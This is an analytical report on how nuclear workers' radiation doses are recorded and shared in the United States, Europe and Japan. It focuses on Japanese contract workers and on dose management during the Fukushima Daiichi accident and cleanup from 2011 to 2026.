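The registers also have a smaller gap at low doses. A plant must monitor adults who are likely to receive more than a tenth of the annual limit from external radiation, and anyone who enters a high-radiation area. A worker who stayed out of those areas and received 0.4 rem at each of five plants could in theory accumulate 2 rem that no plant was required to measure. This is probably rare, because many licensees report everyone they monitor, including visitors.

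All the figures depend on the dosimeters and on the doses that plants assign from them. The NRC does not require plants to report how uncertain their measurements are. If a plant assigns a wrong dose, the register carries the error into the worker's combined record.

### The European passbook

In European countries, by contrast, the record travels with the worker. The 1990 Directive 90/641/Euratom requires that *outside workers*, who work temporarily in a plant's radiation area but are not employed by its operator, receive monitoring equivalent to that of permanent staff. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Information and Regulatory Issues for the Management of International Outside Workers* (2013) explains that countries could use a data network, an individual document or both. The usual document is a radiation passbook, which each site updates and stamps before the worker moves on.

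In 2012 a network of regulators from 31 European countries approved a common model for workers' dose records. It has sections for the worker's identity, the employer, medical checks, training, the official dose up to the day of issue and the dose from each later job. The text is in the national language and English, so that staff at a Finnish plant can read a Spanish contractor's record.

The passbook's advantage over the American register is that a plant can read it at the gate and refuse a worker who has no allowance left. This works only if the passbook is complete. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that workers may lose their passbooks and that some may have several, which in effect gives them several allowances. The agency also concedes that nothing can fully prevent a worker from concealing an earlier job, though prompt entries and a request for official results from the home country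 make it harder. It does not estimate how often these things happen.

Even an honest worker with one passbook may arrive with an incomplete official record. Workers usually wear an electronic dosimeter that gives a running total and a passive one that a laboratory reads, often only every one to three months, to determine the official dose. A worker who finishes one outage on Friday and starts another on Monday has no official dose yet for the first. Germany handles the delay by accepting the electronic figure for the missing period, which seems sensible. Other plants then have to decide whether they trust a foreign operator's electronic dosimeters.

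The same doses can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The agency's 2011 survey of 12 countries found that seven European Union members counted annual dose by calendar year and three over any consecutive twelve months. A worker who receives 15 mSv in December and 15 mSv in January stays within a 20 mSv annual limit under calendar-year counting but exceeds it under the twelve-month method. Germany and Austria also had a lifetime occupational limit of 400 mSv, which requires a record of the worker's whole career.

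The agency asked what would happen to a worker who lawfully received 40 mSv abroad and then returned to a country with a limit of 20 mSv. Its survey produced no answer, and the agency could say only that the outcome would depend on the home country's law. The agency sees the worker as the only link between jobs in different countries, and thinks the worker should take personal responsibility for keeping the dose history up to date. This advice is practical, but it leaves the worker in much the same position as an American jumper in 1984.

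An electronic system would solve the problem of lost booklets. The draft of Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which replaced the European Union's earlier rules, called for a data system for individual monitoring, and the regulators' network was testing a way for countries to exchange passbook data online. A shared system could join records, as the American register does, and let sites stop a worker at the gate, as the passbook does, if sites enter doses promptly and countries agree on how to identify a worker.

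### Japan's register and handbook

Japan uses both a central register and a handbook for each worker. Two records should make it easier to notice when one is incomplete. But neither can show a worker's true dose if nobody measured it correctly. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, some workers had shielded dosimeters or none at all, as described in a later section.

According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dose constraints* (2011), Japan's Radiation Council, which advises the government on radiation rules, saw no need to write dose constraints into the regulations because it thought the country's dose management was good enough to keep workers within the limit. The council also argued that uniform constraints would hinder flexible management at each facility. That may be a fair argument about individual limits, if the readings are right, but it leaves out how many people share the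 work and how large their combined dose becomes.

### A working register and the total dose

Suppose the worker with jobs at three plants has an accurate, up-to-date record. At the third plant, the operator sees that the worker has already received 4 rem and allows only 1 more. A second worker must finish the job and receives the remaining 1 rem plus the entry overhead, so the collective dose is slightly more than 6 rem instead of exactly 6. The register has kept the first worker within the limit, but only by making the operator spread the dose.

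The collective dose could also be much larger without a register showing any breach of the annual limit. If all 81,608 people monitored at American light-water reactors in 2024 had received 4.9 rem, which is within the limit, their collective dose would have been about 400,000 person-rem, some 80 times the real figure.

The collective dose in the table is 4,903 person-rem whether or not each worker's records from different plants are joined, because the sum does not depend on who received the doses. Counting the people who shared that dose requires joining the records. Otherwise, an industry that sent the same small crew from plant to plant would seem to be spreading its dose over a large workforce, and its average doses would look lower than they were.

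The totals are still useful for judging plants. The NRC reports that boiling-water reactors averaged 95 person-rem each in 2024 and pressurised-water reactors averaged 32, and it uses the dose data to help plan inspections. An inspector can ask why one plant's total is much higher than another's, but the register sets no total at which work must stop.

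## Contract maintenance workers in Japan

Japan has had a national dose register since the late 1970s, but it has never limited how many people may share the dose from an outage. The number has been very large, and most of these workers have been employed by contractors rather than the plant's operator. Hecht (2013), in *Nuclear Janitors*, traces this system to the early 1970s and reports that contractors have supplied nearly 90% of the labour in Japanese nuclear plants since the late 1980s.

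### From the utility to the labour supplier

A Japanese utility typically gives outage work to a large contractor, such as the company that built the reactor. The contractor divides the work among smaller firms, which divide it again. Hecht counts up to eight levels of subcontractor. Takaki (2014), in *Listen To Their Silent Cry*, found about six in the early 1980s around Wakasa Bay in Fukui Prefecture, a coast with many reactors. Takaki surveyed workers and their families there in 1986 and 1987, and returned for at least ten more interviews in 2012 and 2013. A firm at the bottom often had no office and consisted of a few day workers. Its owner might take a cut of their wages and also do contaminated work beside them.

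The lowest-ranking workers go in first to scrub floors, walls, pipes and tools in the most radioactive areas, so that the skilled workers who follow can stay longer. According to Takaki, they also wash contaminated masks, remove filters and put up shields for the people who repair valves.

Hecht describes the hierarchy as a way to spread dose over many workers. It does, but cleaning and shielding also lower the dose rate, so the collective dose could rise or fall. If the cleaners receive 20 person-mSv and spare the fitters 50, the total falls by 30. If they spare the fitters only 10, the total rises by 10, and the operator gains mainly because the fitters have more of their dose allowance left. Hecht gives no figures on which outcome was more common.

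### Recruitment, pay and dismissal

In 1979 the writer Kunio Horie published a book about working undercover in nuclear plants. He called the workers "nuclear gypsies" because they moved from one plant to the next. The label is derogatory to both the workers and the Romani people.

Horie's book appears to be one of two memoirs from the late 1970s that Hecht describes, written by men who had worked at different levels of the system. Both men wrote that workers often took off protective equipment or skipped safety procedures to finish sooner, sometimes under pressure from others. In Global Voices' *A Nuclear Gypsy's Tale* (2011), another worker recalls pulling himself through a manhole, feeling something squeeze his head and hearing a pounding in his ears. Inexperience slows newcomers down, and fear like this probably slows them further.

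Yuki Tanaka described the recruits in a short 1986 study, which Hecht quotes. They were mostly unskilled and fairly old, unlike the American jumpers in their twenties. Some were miners who had lost their jobs when the government changed its energy policy. Others were farmers in the slack season, retired local people, day labourers from the poor districts of Osaka and Tokyo, or members of the buraku minority, who face discrimination as descendants of outcasts. In the worst cases, Tanaka wrote, members of yakuza crime syndicates used intimidation to recruit enough workers for an inspection.

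Jobin (2011), in *Dying for TEPCO?*, points out that contract workers ranged from cleaners to highly qualified technicians who supervised maintenance. Many of the technicians had permanent jobs with specialist firms. Miura (2000), in *Genpatsu Gypsies*, portrays nearly all subcontracted workers as temporary labourers who worked for one to three months at a time, two or three times a year, but this describes only part of the contract workforce.

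Many of the workers in Takaki's survey were poorly paid. One wage schedule shows earnings of 159,470 yen for November 1984, a little over half of Takaki's figure of 300,000 yen for the national wage that year. A man who worked for a third-level subcontractor told Takaki that some people ranked below him earned more than he did, but received higher doses and had no employee health insurance. They would have had to pay 30% of their medical bills, compared with 10% for insured employees. Takaki concludes that the industry paid workers for their exposure rather than their hours. One man's comparison is weak evidence for that, but it does suggest that some people accepted more radiation for more money.

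According to Hecht, subcontractors kept the labourers at work until they reached their permitted dose, then let them go until the next time. Miura reports that Japan had limits of 1 mSv a day, 30 mSv per three months and 50 mSv a year until 1990, when the government dropped the daily and quarterly limits. A worker could then lawfully receive the whole year's 50 mSv in one outage. Japan later added a limit of 100 mSv over five years.

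Workers who expect to lose their jobs when they reach the dose limit have a reason to hide their exposure. Kenji Higuchi, a photojournalist who had interviewed about 80 plant workers by 1993, told Miura that they often took off their dosimeters, either on an overseer's orders or by choice. They also took off their masks, which fogged up in temperatures of 30 to 50°C, and breathed in contaminated air. A dosimeter worn on the chest does not measure the dose from radioactive dust inside the lungs.

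### Fieldwork in Tomioka

In 2002 the sociologist Paul Jobin interviewed contract workers in Tomioka, the town beside the Fukushima Daini plant, and met many of them in a cheap hotel. He recalls in *The Hermeneutics of Radiation and the Three Tsunamis* (Jobin, 2021) that few had heard of Chernobyl and that most felt confident about working in the plants but were more reluctant to discuss their own exposure.

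An official at the local labour standards office showed Jobin records of contract workers who had become seriously ill but could not apply for compensation because their recorded doses were too low. Jobin's interviews made him doubt those records. A Mr Yokota, who ran a small firm supplying workers to reactor manufacturers, told him that he had helped to falsify workers' health records, and showed him the "no abnormality detected" stamp he had used. Hecht adds that Yokota had stamped reports in which blood tests showed possible early signs of cancer or leukaemia.

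Yokota was admitting to his own misconduct and had kept the stamp, so there is little reason to doubt that he used it. He also had a grievance, because he was ill and out of work and the plant's operator had refused to help him. His account is good evidence of what happened at his firm, but not of how many other firms did the same. The stamp hid medical results rather than doses, so a worker with an accurate dose record could still have missed a warning from his blood test.

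Jobin overstated the problem when he wrote in 2011 that contract workers had no access to their cumulative dose because the regulator added up doses only plant by plant. The regulator's published tables do give doses that way, but Japan also had the central register and individual handbooks. Jobin himself cites a dead welder's handbook that recorded the man's total dose over ten years.

### Who received the dose

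Operators' reports to the regulator list their own staff separately from all other workers. In the table, the figures for Fukushima Daiichi before the 2011 accident come from a series of reports by its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). An earlier edition in that series covers fiscal 2001. The national figures come from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an antinuclear group in Tokyo that compiles the reports from all commercial plants. CNIC (2020) covers fiscal 2018, and a later CNIC table covers fiscal 2022. A Japanese fiscal year begins in April.

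| Fiscal year | Plants | Contract workers' share of people | Contract workers' share of dose | Average dose, contract workers (mSv) | Average dose, staff (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Fukushima Daiichi | 91% | 96% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 2002 | Fukushima Daiichi | 91% | 97% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 2003 | Fukushima Daiichi | 91% | 96% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 2004 | Fukushima Daiichi | 89% | 97% | 2.8 | 0.7 |
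| 2005 | Fukushima Daiichi | 88% | 95% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2018 | All commercial plants | 82% | 95% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2022 | All commercial plants | 82% | 96% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2022 | All except Fukushima Daiichi | 80% | 98% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

In 2022, contract workers made up 43,427 of the 53,137 people in the national dose total and received 29.83 of the 31.11 person-sieverts. Contract workers at Fukushima Daiichi, which has dominated the national dose since the accident, received 23.29 person-sieverts of this. At the other plants, contract workers received an even larger share of the dose, and their average dose was about ten times that of the staff, so the Fukushima cleanup does not explain the unequal shares.

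The 2022 national totals are the sum of the figures for 18 plants, so people who worked at more than one are counted more than once, as they are in the separate American plant reports. The true average for contract workers was therefore above 0.7 mSv. Staff presumably move between plants less often, so the gap between the two groups is probably wider than the table shows.

Sources also differ on the size of the workforce in 2009. Jobin reports more than 80,000 contract workers and 10,000 regular employees, while Hecht, citing Jobin's later work, gives a total of just over 80,000. On either count, contract workers made up close to nine-tenths of the workforce.

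The division between contract workers and utility staff has continued since 2022. In fiscal 2023, subcontracted workers made up 88% of the workforce at Fukushima Daiichi and more than 80% at other plants, according to Tanimura's *Reference Material*, CNIC's notes on that year. TEPCO's annual dose report, *放射線業務従事者の線量管理状況* (2025), shows that 3,634 contract workers at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant received a collective dose of 0.22 person-sieverts in fiscal 2024, while the dose to 1,160 staff rounded to zero.

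### Low averages and few breaches

The average dose for contract workers is low, at 0.7 mSv, because most of them receive hardly any dose. In 2022, 72% of the contract entries in the CNIC table were for 0.1 mSv or less, and only 1,837, about 4%, were above 5 mSv. This 4% accounted for at least 46% of the contract workers' collective dose, assuming everyone in the group received the minimum for their dose band.

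Breaches of the individual dose limit are rare because the workforce is so large. Fewer than 1,500 people could have received the contract workers' entire dose for 2022 at 20 mSv each, and the plants had nearly 30 times that many contract entries. An operator could give all the dose to contractors and keep each of them well below the limit, provided it rotated the people in the jobs with the highest exposure.

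TEPCO's figures for fiscal 2004 suggest that somebody was managing individual doses closely at Fukushima Daiichi. That year, 677 contract workers received between 5 and 10 mSv, 454 between 10 and 15, and 301 between 15 and 20. The highest dose was 19.35 mSv, although the law allowed up to 50 in a single year. If supervisors had paid no attention to 20 mSv, a few of the 301 workers in the highest group would almost certainly have exceeded it.

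Jobin notes that officially only 21 people in Japan received 20 mSv or more between 2003 and 2009, and takes this as a sign of how much exposure went unseen. The number would be this low if workers took off their dosimeters as they neared 20 mSv, but also if supervisors took them off the job at that point, which would be an innocent explanation. Both probably happened, and we cannot tell from the dose tables in what proportion.

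### The case for the system

A good argument for Japan's use of contractors is that outages need specialists whom no single plant could keep busy all year. Hecht accepts that workers at the upper levels were mostly salaried technicians who built up considerable expertise by going from plant to plant. If a specialist firm can repair a valve in half the time, sending in the utility's own fitters would increase the collective dose. The argument is much weaker for scrubbing floors and washing masks, which a utility could teach its own staff to do. Jobin thinks the original purpose of subcontracting was to save on labour costs, not necessarily to hide the collective dose.

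The other defence is that doses were lawful. Miura cites the central register's figures for fiscal 1999, which cover 64,922 workers. Of these, 91.4% received less than 5 mSv, 36 people received more than 20 mSv and none received more than 50 mSv. The register's operators concluded that plants had observed the limit, which is correct if the readings were recorded honestly. They did not address the collective dose.

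A health survey published in March 2010 also gave the industry some support. According to Jobin, it followed 212,000 of the 277,000 people who had worked in Japanese nuclear plants, and found significantly raised mortality for only one type of leukaemia. He objects that it counted deaths and left out people living with cancer, which is a limitation especially for cancers that patients often survive.

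### Compensation claims

Japanese workers can receive compensation for cancer even if all their doses were lawful. For leukaemia, the usual criterion is an average of at least 5 mSv per year of radiation work, a quarter of the yearly average allowed under the five-year limit. Somebody who worked for four years would need a total of at least 20 mSv. Jobin explains that this criterion applies only to a few types of cancer. Jiji Press' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation* (2026) confirms that the threshold for leukaemia was still 5 mSv a year in August 2026.

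Few people received compensation before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. Jobin counted eight successful claims between 1991 and 2002, and nine in all by the time of the accident. Hecht, citing a later count by Jobin, gives no more than six cancer cases since 1991 but lists victims of plant accidents separately, which may explain some of the difference. Tanimura (2025) reports in *Reference Material* that by October 2025 the authorities had accepted 17 more claims from people who worked at the plant after the accident.

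Mr Nagao, one of the earlier successful claimants, received 70 mSv at the two Fukushima plants between 1977 and 1982. Doctors diagnosed him with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 1998. He applied in 2002 and won with the help of a support network, but a court dismissed his separate lawsuit against TEPCO in 2009. Jobin complains that the judge did not examine the medical opinions supporting Nagao.

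Other cases never reached a decision. The welder whose handbook Jobin cites died of leukaemia at 46, after ten years with a TEPCO subcontractor. His recorded dose of 75 mSv, or 7.5 mSv a year, was well above the criterion. TEPCO offered his family consolation money without admitting liability, and they decided not to apply. Miura reports that two sick workers, Kunio Murai and Ryusuke Umeda, tried to sue their employers, received threats from gangsters and dropped their cases after subcontractors offered them 6 million and 1.06 million yen. Some families also feared the stigma of having a relative exposed to radiation.

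The small number of awards therefore doesn't show that few people became ill from their work. But activists' estimates of several hundred deaths are also unreliable. According to Miura, antinuclear groups counted 200 deaths among plant workers in Fukushima and Fukui prefectures between 1970 and 1983, and estimated from this that radiation had killed 300 to 400 workers nationally. They later raised the estimate to about 700. Many of the hundreds of thousands of people who have worked in the plants would have died in those years anyway, and Miura doesn't compare the groups' figures with the number of deaths expected without radiation.

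The recorded doses allow a rougher but more defensible estimate. Workers at Fukushima Daiichi received about 102 person-sieverts in fiscal years 2001 to 2005. At ICRP's figure of 5% per sievert, this implies about five eventual cases of cancer or heritable disease. Nobody could distinguish those cases from the cancers that would occur anyway among the nearly 10,000 people who worked there each year.

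Dose spreading can also prevent workers from getting compensation. A worker who receives 20 mSv in a single year on the job and later develops leukaemia easily meets the compensation criterion. If five workers had received 4 mSv each instead, none would meet it, although their combined risk would be the same under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. A claim by any of the five who became ill would probably fail, even though their dose was lawful and accurately recorded.

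## The Fukushima Daiichi accident and cleanup, 2011 to 2026

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. TEPCO needed workers to keep water on the fuel in areas where nobody could safely stay for long. Contractors already supplied most of the plant's labour, and TEPCO now needed thousands more people. The tsunami had also destroyed much of the equipment for measuring workers' radiation doses.

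### The emergency limit

Japan already had a separate limit of 100 mSv for emergency work. On 14 March the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare raised it to 250 mSv for this plant, effective the next day. In its published account of the response, the ministry gives three reasons: ICRP's advice for serious accidents allowed up to about 500 mSv, or more to save lives; doses under 250 mSv were unlikely to cause immediate radiation sickness; and the government's Radiation Council agreed to the change.

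Iida (2026), in *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, objects that the ministry consulted the council hastily and has never properly explained why 250 mSv was valid. Iida works for the Tokyo Occupational Safety and Health Center, which campaigns for workers. The ministry's reasons support 250 mSv as a guard against immediate illness but barely cover cancer. ICRP's risk estimate of 5% per sievert implies an added cancer risk of about 1.25% at the new limit and 0.5% at the old one.

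The ministry withdrew the higher limit in stages. From 1 November 2011, the limit for most newcomers returned to 100 mSv, but people working in or beside the reactor buildings to keep the reactors cool or prevent releases could still receive up to 250 mSv. The government declared the reactors stable on 16 December and ended the exemption, except for about 50 TEPCO specialists, who kept the higher limit until the end of April 2012.

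Of the about 20,000 people who did emergency work, 174 received more than 100 mSv, including 150 TEPCO employees. Six people, all TEPCO employees, received more than 250 mSv. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2013) had counted 167 people above 100 mSv, and later corrections to internal doses probably account for the other seven.

The highest dose was 679 mSv, of which 590 mSv came from radioactive material inside the worker's body. The ministry thinks the six worked in the main control room without charcoal filters in their masks, and ate and drank there after the first explosion. TEPCO generally dated such intakes to 12 March, when the limit was still 100 mSv, so raising the limit later can't have led to these doses.

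The higher limit also did little to reduce the number of workers TEPCO had to recruit. In the first year, 76 people received more than 100 mSv from radiation outside the body. If each received the midpoint of their dose band, the excess over 100 mSv totaled about 2.4 person-sieverts. In principle, 24 newcomers could have taken this excess at 100 mSv each, ignoring entry overhead. But they could not have replaced operators who knew the plant well enough to work there without lights or instruments, and the case for a higher limit was strongest for those few operators.

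Soviet commanders also used a 250 mSv limit at Chernobyl in 1986, but they relied much more heavily on rotating large numbers of men. Remote-controlled machines had failed on the roofs beside the destroyed reactor, so the army sent up more than 3,000 soldiers to shovel radioactive debris over the edge. Each man ran out on a signal, worked for anywhere from under a minute to a few minutes, and ran back. A dose of 250 mSv in two minutes implies a field of 7.5 sieverts an hour, where an hour's exposure would probably be fatal. A small crew could not have done the job under any individual limit. If 3,000 men had each received the full 250 mSv, their collective dose would have been 750 person-sieverts, nearly as much as all the workers at Fukushima Daiichi received in the 14 years after its accident.

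### One dosimeter per group

To apply the higher limit, TEPCO had to know each worker's dose. The tsunami disabled many of the electronic dosimeters that sound an alarm, and from 15 to 30 March TEPCO issued only one to each work group. The company said it had chosen groups working where the radiation was fairly even. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare points out that highly radioactive material lay scattered around the site, so one person could receive a far higher dose than the colleague wearing the dosimeter. On 31 March the ministry told TEPCO to give everyone a dosimeter, and the company did so the next day with instruments from other plants.

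The individual dose records are least reliable for those two weeks, when doses were at their highest. The ministry's monthly figures imply a collective dose of 86 person-sieverts for the 3,982 people who worked there in March 2011, about a third of the total through March 2012. By July the workforce had nearly doubled to 7,872, but its collective dose for the month had fallen to 18 person-sieverts. In December, 6,600 people received a collective dose of 9 person-sieverts.

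Staff wrote names, employers and doses on paper and then had to match them. In July 2011 TEPCO still could not identify as many as 174 people in its records, and it never found ten of them. Coincidentally, 174 is also the number of workers who exceeded 100 mSv. Workers could not easily keep their own count either, because TEPCO did not begin giving them a printed receipt for each day's dose until 16 August.

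Internal doses took longer to finalize. TEPCO and its contractors had used different methods to estimate what workers had inhaled. In 2013 the ministry changed the internal doses of 450 workers to make them consistent, raising 431 of them by an average of 5 mSv and one by 48.9 mSv. It also corrected 29 errors, such as mixed-up data, and changed another 142 workers' doses after a second review.

Until around May 2011, newcomers to the site received about half an hour's training on the effects of radiation, dose control and protective equipment. In tests that September, masks leaked by an average of 17% on people who wore glasses, and by 56% in the worst case. Replacing workers as they use up their dose allowances means constantly training new ones, and each newcomer's mistakes add to the dose.

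### Lead over the dosimeters

In July 2012 the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported that an executive of Build-Up, a small subcontractor, had told his crew at Fukushima Daiichi in December 2011 to cover their dosimeters with lead plates. Some of the men refused. The company's president admitted that nine workers had used the covers but said they had done so only once.

The executive reportedly told the men that anyone who reached 50 mSv could not work at a nuclear plant for the rest of the year. He was right about the rule. In the year after the accident, 351 contract workers at Fukushima Daiichi exceeded 50 mSv.

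Suppose a worker has received 45 mSv and gets 1 mSv each day, so he can work five more days before reaching the 50 mSv limit. If a lead cover reduces his dosimeter's reading by 30%, he can work seven days before his record reaches 50 mSv, though his true dose will be 52 mSv. He earns two more days' pay, and his employer keeps a trained worker for that time. Neither the plant operator nor the dose register's staff detects the difference, and if he later falls ill and applies for compensation, his record will understate his dose.

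On 29 October 2012 the ministry issued seven instructions in response. Protective suits were to have a transparent chest pocket so that others could see the dosimeter. Employers were to record the higher of the readings from the electronic dosimeter and the glass badge that gives the official dose, set alarms close to the highest dose they expected, and give workers their doses in writing. These are sensible checks on a worker who cheats alone, but they are less useful when the supervisor hands out the lead shielding.

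To address workers hiding their doses, the ministry also instructed employers to swap workers with high cumulative doses for workers with low ones, which would spread the dose across more people. This would keep the high-dose workers within the limit, but it would remove their reason to hide their doses only if their employers had other paid work for them. In the same instruction, the ministry asked employers to stay in close contact with workers near the limit, but such contact did not guarantee them a job.

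### Five-year accounts

Outside emergencies, a Japanese worker may receive up to 50 mSv in one year and 100 mSv in five. Japan's regulations count the five years in fixed periods starting in April 2001, rather than as a rolling window, so periods ended in March 2006, 2011, 2016, 2021 and 2026. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2025) therefore counts cumulative doses at the plant from April 2021.

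A worker's count toward the five-year limit resets to zero at the end of each five-year period. A worker could lawfully receive nothing for the first three years of one period, 50 mSv in each of its last two years, and 50 mSv in each of the first two years of the next. That is 200 mSv in four years, twice what the limit seems to allow in five. The American quarterly limit had the same weakness on a shorter timescale.

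Doses from emergency work counted against this allowance. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's guidelines for emergency workers cover any ordinary radiation work they did in the same five-year period as the accident. A fitter who received 70 mSv between April and December 2011 therefore had 30 mSv left until the end of March 2016. One who received more than 100 mSv had none left until the period ended.

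From April 2016, the ministry's revised guidelines required longer-term dose control for anyone whose emergency dose had exceeded the ordinary limits. Emergency workers also keep a right to medical checks, with yearly eye examinations for those above 50 mSv and cancer screening for those above 100 mSv. Allowances started again for workers who had not exceeded those limits, although under LNT the risk from their earlier doses remained.

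Between April 2021 and late 2025, 186 contract workers received more than 50 mSv at the plant, one of them more than 75 mSv. No one else exceeded 50 mSv. The dose count reset again on 1 April 2026, and each of the 186 had a new allowance of 100 mSv.

According to Iida, TEPCO sets a lower target of 20 mSv a year. A worker who stays within it cannot exceed 100 mSv in five years, so the five-year reset makes little practical difference. The annual figures do not suggest that TEPCO held back high-dose work until a new period began. The number of people above 20 mSv fell from 598 in the last year of the 2011–2016 period to 216 in the next year. Nobody exceeded 20 mSv in the year before or after the 2021 reset, and the collective dose fell slightly.

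It is too early to judge the 2026 reset of dose allowances. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Exposure Dose Distribution of the Workers at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2026) lists no workers above 10 mSv for March 2026, nine for April, and none for May. All nine were contract workers, and the highest dose was 12.8 mSv. April began new annual and five-year dose periods, so supervisors may have delayed work until workers had new dose allowances, but the timing of a single job could equally explain the nine cases.

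### Workers and doses by year

The table uses the ministry's worker counts and average doses to October 2025. Multiplying them gives the collective dose. The first row covers 13 months, from March 2011 to March 2012, and the last covers six months.

| Fiscal year | TEPCO workers | TEPCO dose (person-Sv) | TEPCO average (mSv) | TEPCO maximum (mSv) | Contract workers | Contract dose (person-Sv) | Contract average (mSv) | Contract maximum (mSv) |
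|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3,415 | 85.9 | 25.15 | 678.8 | 17,723 | 178.5 | 10.07 | 238.4 |
| 2012 | 1,626 | 7.3 | 4.49 | 54.1 | 12,116 | 71.5 | 5.90 | 43.3 |
| 2013 | 1,692 | 5.5 | 3.24 | 41.9 | 13,054 | 71.9 | 5.51 | 41.4 |
| 2014 | 1,688 | 3.9 | 2.30 | 29.5 | 19,042 | 100.7 | 5.29 | 39.9 |
| 2015 | 1,697 | 3.1 | 1.85 | 24.0 | 16,499 | 74.6 | 4.52 | 43.2 |
| 2016 | 1,678 | 2.1 | 1.27 | 14.8 | 14,157 | 43.7 | 3.09 | 38.8 |
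| 2017 | 1,530 | 1.8 | 1.15 | 15.9 | 12,413 | 35.7 | 2.88 | 32.7 |
| 2018 | 1,443 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 15.6 | 9,863 | 26.1 | 2.65 | 19.9 |
| 2019 | 1,384 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 13.9 | 9,324 | 25.8 | 2.77 | 19.6 |
| 2020 | 1,337 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 14.8 | 8,982 | 25.5 | 2.84 | 19.3 |
| 2021 | 1,358 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 13.1 | 8,779 | 24.3 | 2.77 | 17.5 |
| 2022 | 1,412 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 11.8 | 9,902 | 23.3 | 2.35 | 17.6 |
| 2023 | 1,416 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 13.8 | 10,529 | 25.2 | 2.39 | 17.0 |
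| 2024 | 1,410 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 11.5 | 10,499 | 23.8 | 2.27 | 16.8 |
| 2025 (April to September) | 1,362 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 5.9 | 8,727 | 9.7 | 1.11 | 15.5 |

In May 2026 the workforce was 7,855, made up of 971 TEPCO employees and 6,884 contract workers. Only 14 people, all contract workers, received more than 5 mSv that month.

During the emergency, TEPCO's own staff received about a third of the first year's total dose, and their average dose was much higher than that of contract workers, the reverse of the pattern at Japanese plants before the accident. This reversal ended quickly. From fiscal 2012 to 2024, contract workers received 572 of the 604 person-sieverts, about 95%, almost the same share as at this plant before the accident.

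Workers received a collective dose of about 870 person-sieverts up to March 2025. The plant's collective dose in the five fiscal years from 2001 to 2005 was about 102 person-sieverts.

From 2013 to 2014, the average contract worker's dose fell by 4%, but the contract workers' collective dose rose by 40% because there were 46% more of them. A manager who watched only the average would have thought that protection was improving, even though the number of contract workers above 20 mSv rose from 629 to 996. Dose spreading may not have been the reason for the larger workforce, since TEPCO had more work to do as it rushed to build facilities for contaminated water.

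A rush of new workers also brings dangers that dose figures don't measure. Iida reports that work accidents doubled from 32 to 64 in 2014 because of pressure to finish quickly. The workforce, including TEPCO's own staff, grew by 41% that year, so the accident rate rose less, from about 2.2 to 3.1 per thousand workers. In January 2015 workers died in accidents at both Fukushima plants, and the labour minister asked TEPCO's president to take thorough preventive measures.

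TEPCO's *Worker radiation exposure levels* compares the average dose in January 2026 with 1.67 mSv a month, which is 100 mSv divided by 60 months. The average was well below that, but most people on the site receive very little radiation, and hiring another thousand office workers would lower the average further without reducing anyone else's dose. In fiscal 2024, about 15% of the workforce received more than 5 mSv, and this group accounted for more than half the collective dose.

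### Rotation, cleaning and machines

Collective dose at the plant fell by 76% between fiscal 2014 and 2024, from 104.6 to 24.8 person-sieverts. Rotating workers can't have caused this, because it doesn't lower the total dose. The fall must have come from weaker radiation, less time spent exposed to it, or both.

The workforce shrank by 43% over the same period, and the average dose fell by 59%. Decontamination, shielding and remote equipment could all have lowered the average, but radioactive decay also lowered it without any action by TEPCO. The accident released roughly equal activities of caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two years, and caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. Caesium-134 gives around 2.7 times as much external dose as caesium-137 for the same activity. On these figures, decay alone would have reduced the external dose rate from the mixture by about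 57% between the middle of fiscal 2014 and the middle of fiscal 2024.

This is very close to the fall in the average dose, but without cleaning and shielding, the average might have stayed level or risen. As outdoor areas became safer, more of the remaining work was in and around the reactor buildings, where the radiation is strongest. The annual totals are not enough to work out how much each measure contributed. That would require the dose rate and hours for each job before and after TEPCO cleaned the area or brought in a machine.

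Individual doses give clearer evidence of rotation. In fiscal 2014, 1,007 people received more than 20 mSv. The number fell to 216 in 2016, 74 in 2017 and zero in 2018. From 2018 to 2020, the highest dose each year was between 19 and 20 mSv, with around 900 people between 10 and 20. Such a sharp cut-off well below the legal limit, like the one at the plant in 2004, is hard to explain unless supervisors were moving people off jobs before they reached 20 mSv.

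Collective dose fell only slightly between fiscal 2018 and 2024, from 27.6 to 24.8 person-sieverts. The highest individual dose was down to 16.8 mSv in 2024. Little caesium-134 was left by 2018, so the rapid decline in radiation from decay was mostly over. The remaining contamination is mainly caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years.

Tanimura reports that TEPCO has postponed full-scale removal of the melted fuel from the early 2030s to 2037 or later because of technical difficulties. A seven-year delay would reduce the radioactivity of the caesium-137 by about 15%, but it would also add seven years of routine work at the site, so the total dose might not fall.

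### Opening the hatch at Unit 2

In fiscal 2024, TEPCO used a remote device to retrieve a small piece of melted fuel from the Unit 2 reactor. Workers first had to build an isolation room to contain contamination and open a hatch into the vessel around the reactor. Iida reports that TEPCO planned a collective dose of 3,000 person-mSv for the work and that the actual dose was about the same. The highest cumulative dose for one person was about 41 mSv.

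Under the ministry's 2015 guidelines, TEPCO must write a dose-reduction specification for any job that might reach 1 person-sievert in total. Its main contractors must write a dose control plan and submit it to the local labour inspectors. The Unit 2 preparations were three times over that threshold. The rule is unusual because it depends on the collective dose, so the operator can't avoid it by adding workers, though it could perhaps do so by dividing the job into several contracts of less than 1 person-sievert each. The rule requires only planning, and work may continue however high the total goes.

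TEPCO says it used its own ALARA meetings to discuss ways to reduce the dose. Staying so close to the planned figure suggests careful control, but it doesn't show that 3,000 person-mSv was as low as reasonably achievable, because a generous plan is easy to meet.

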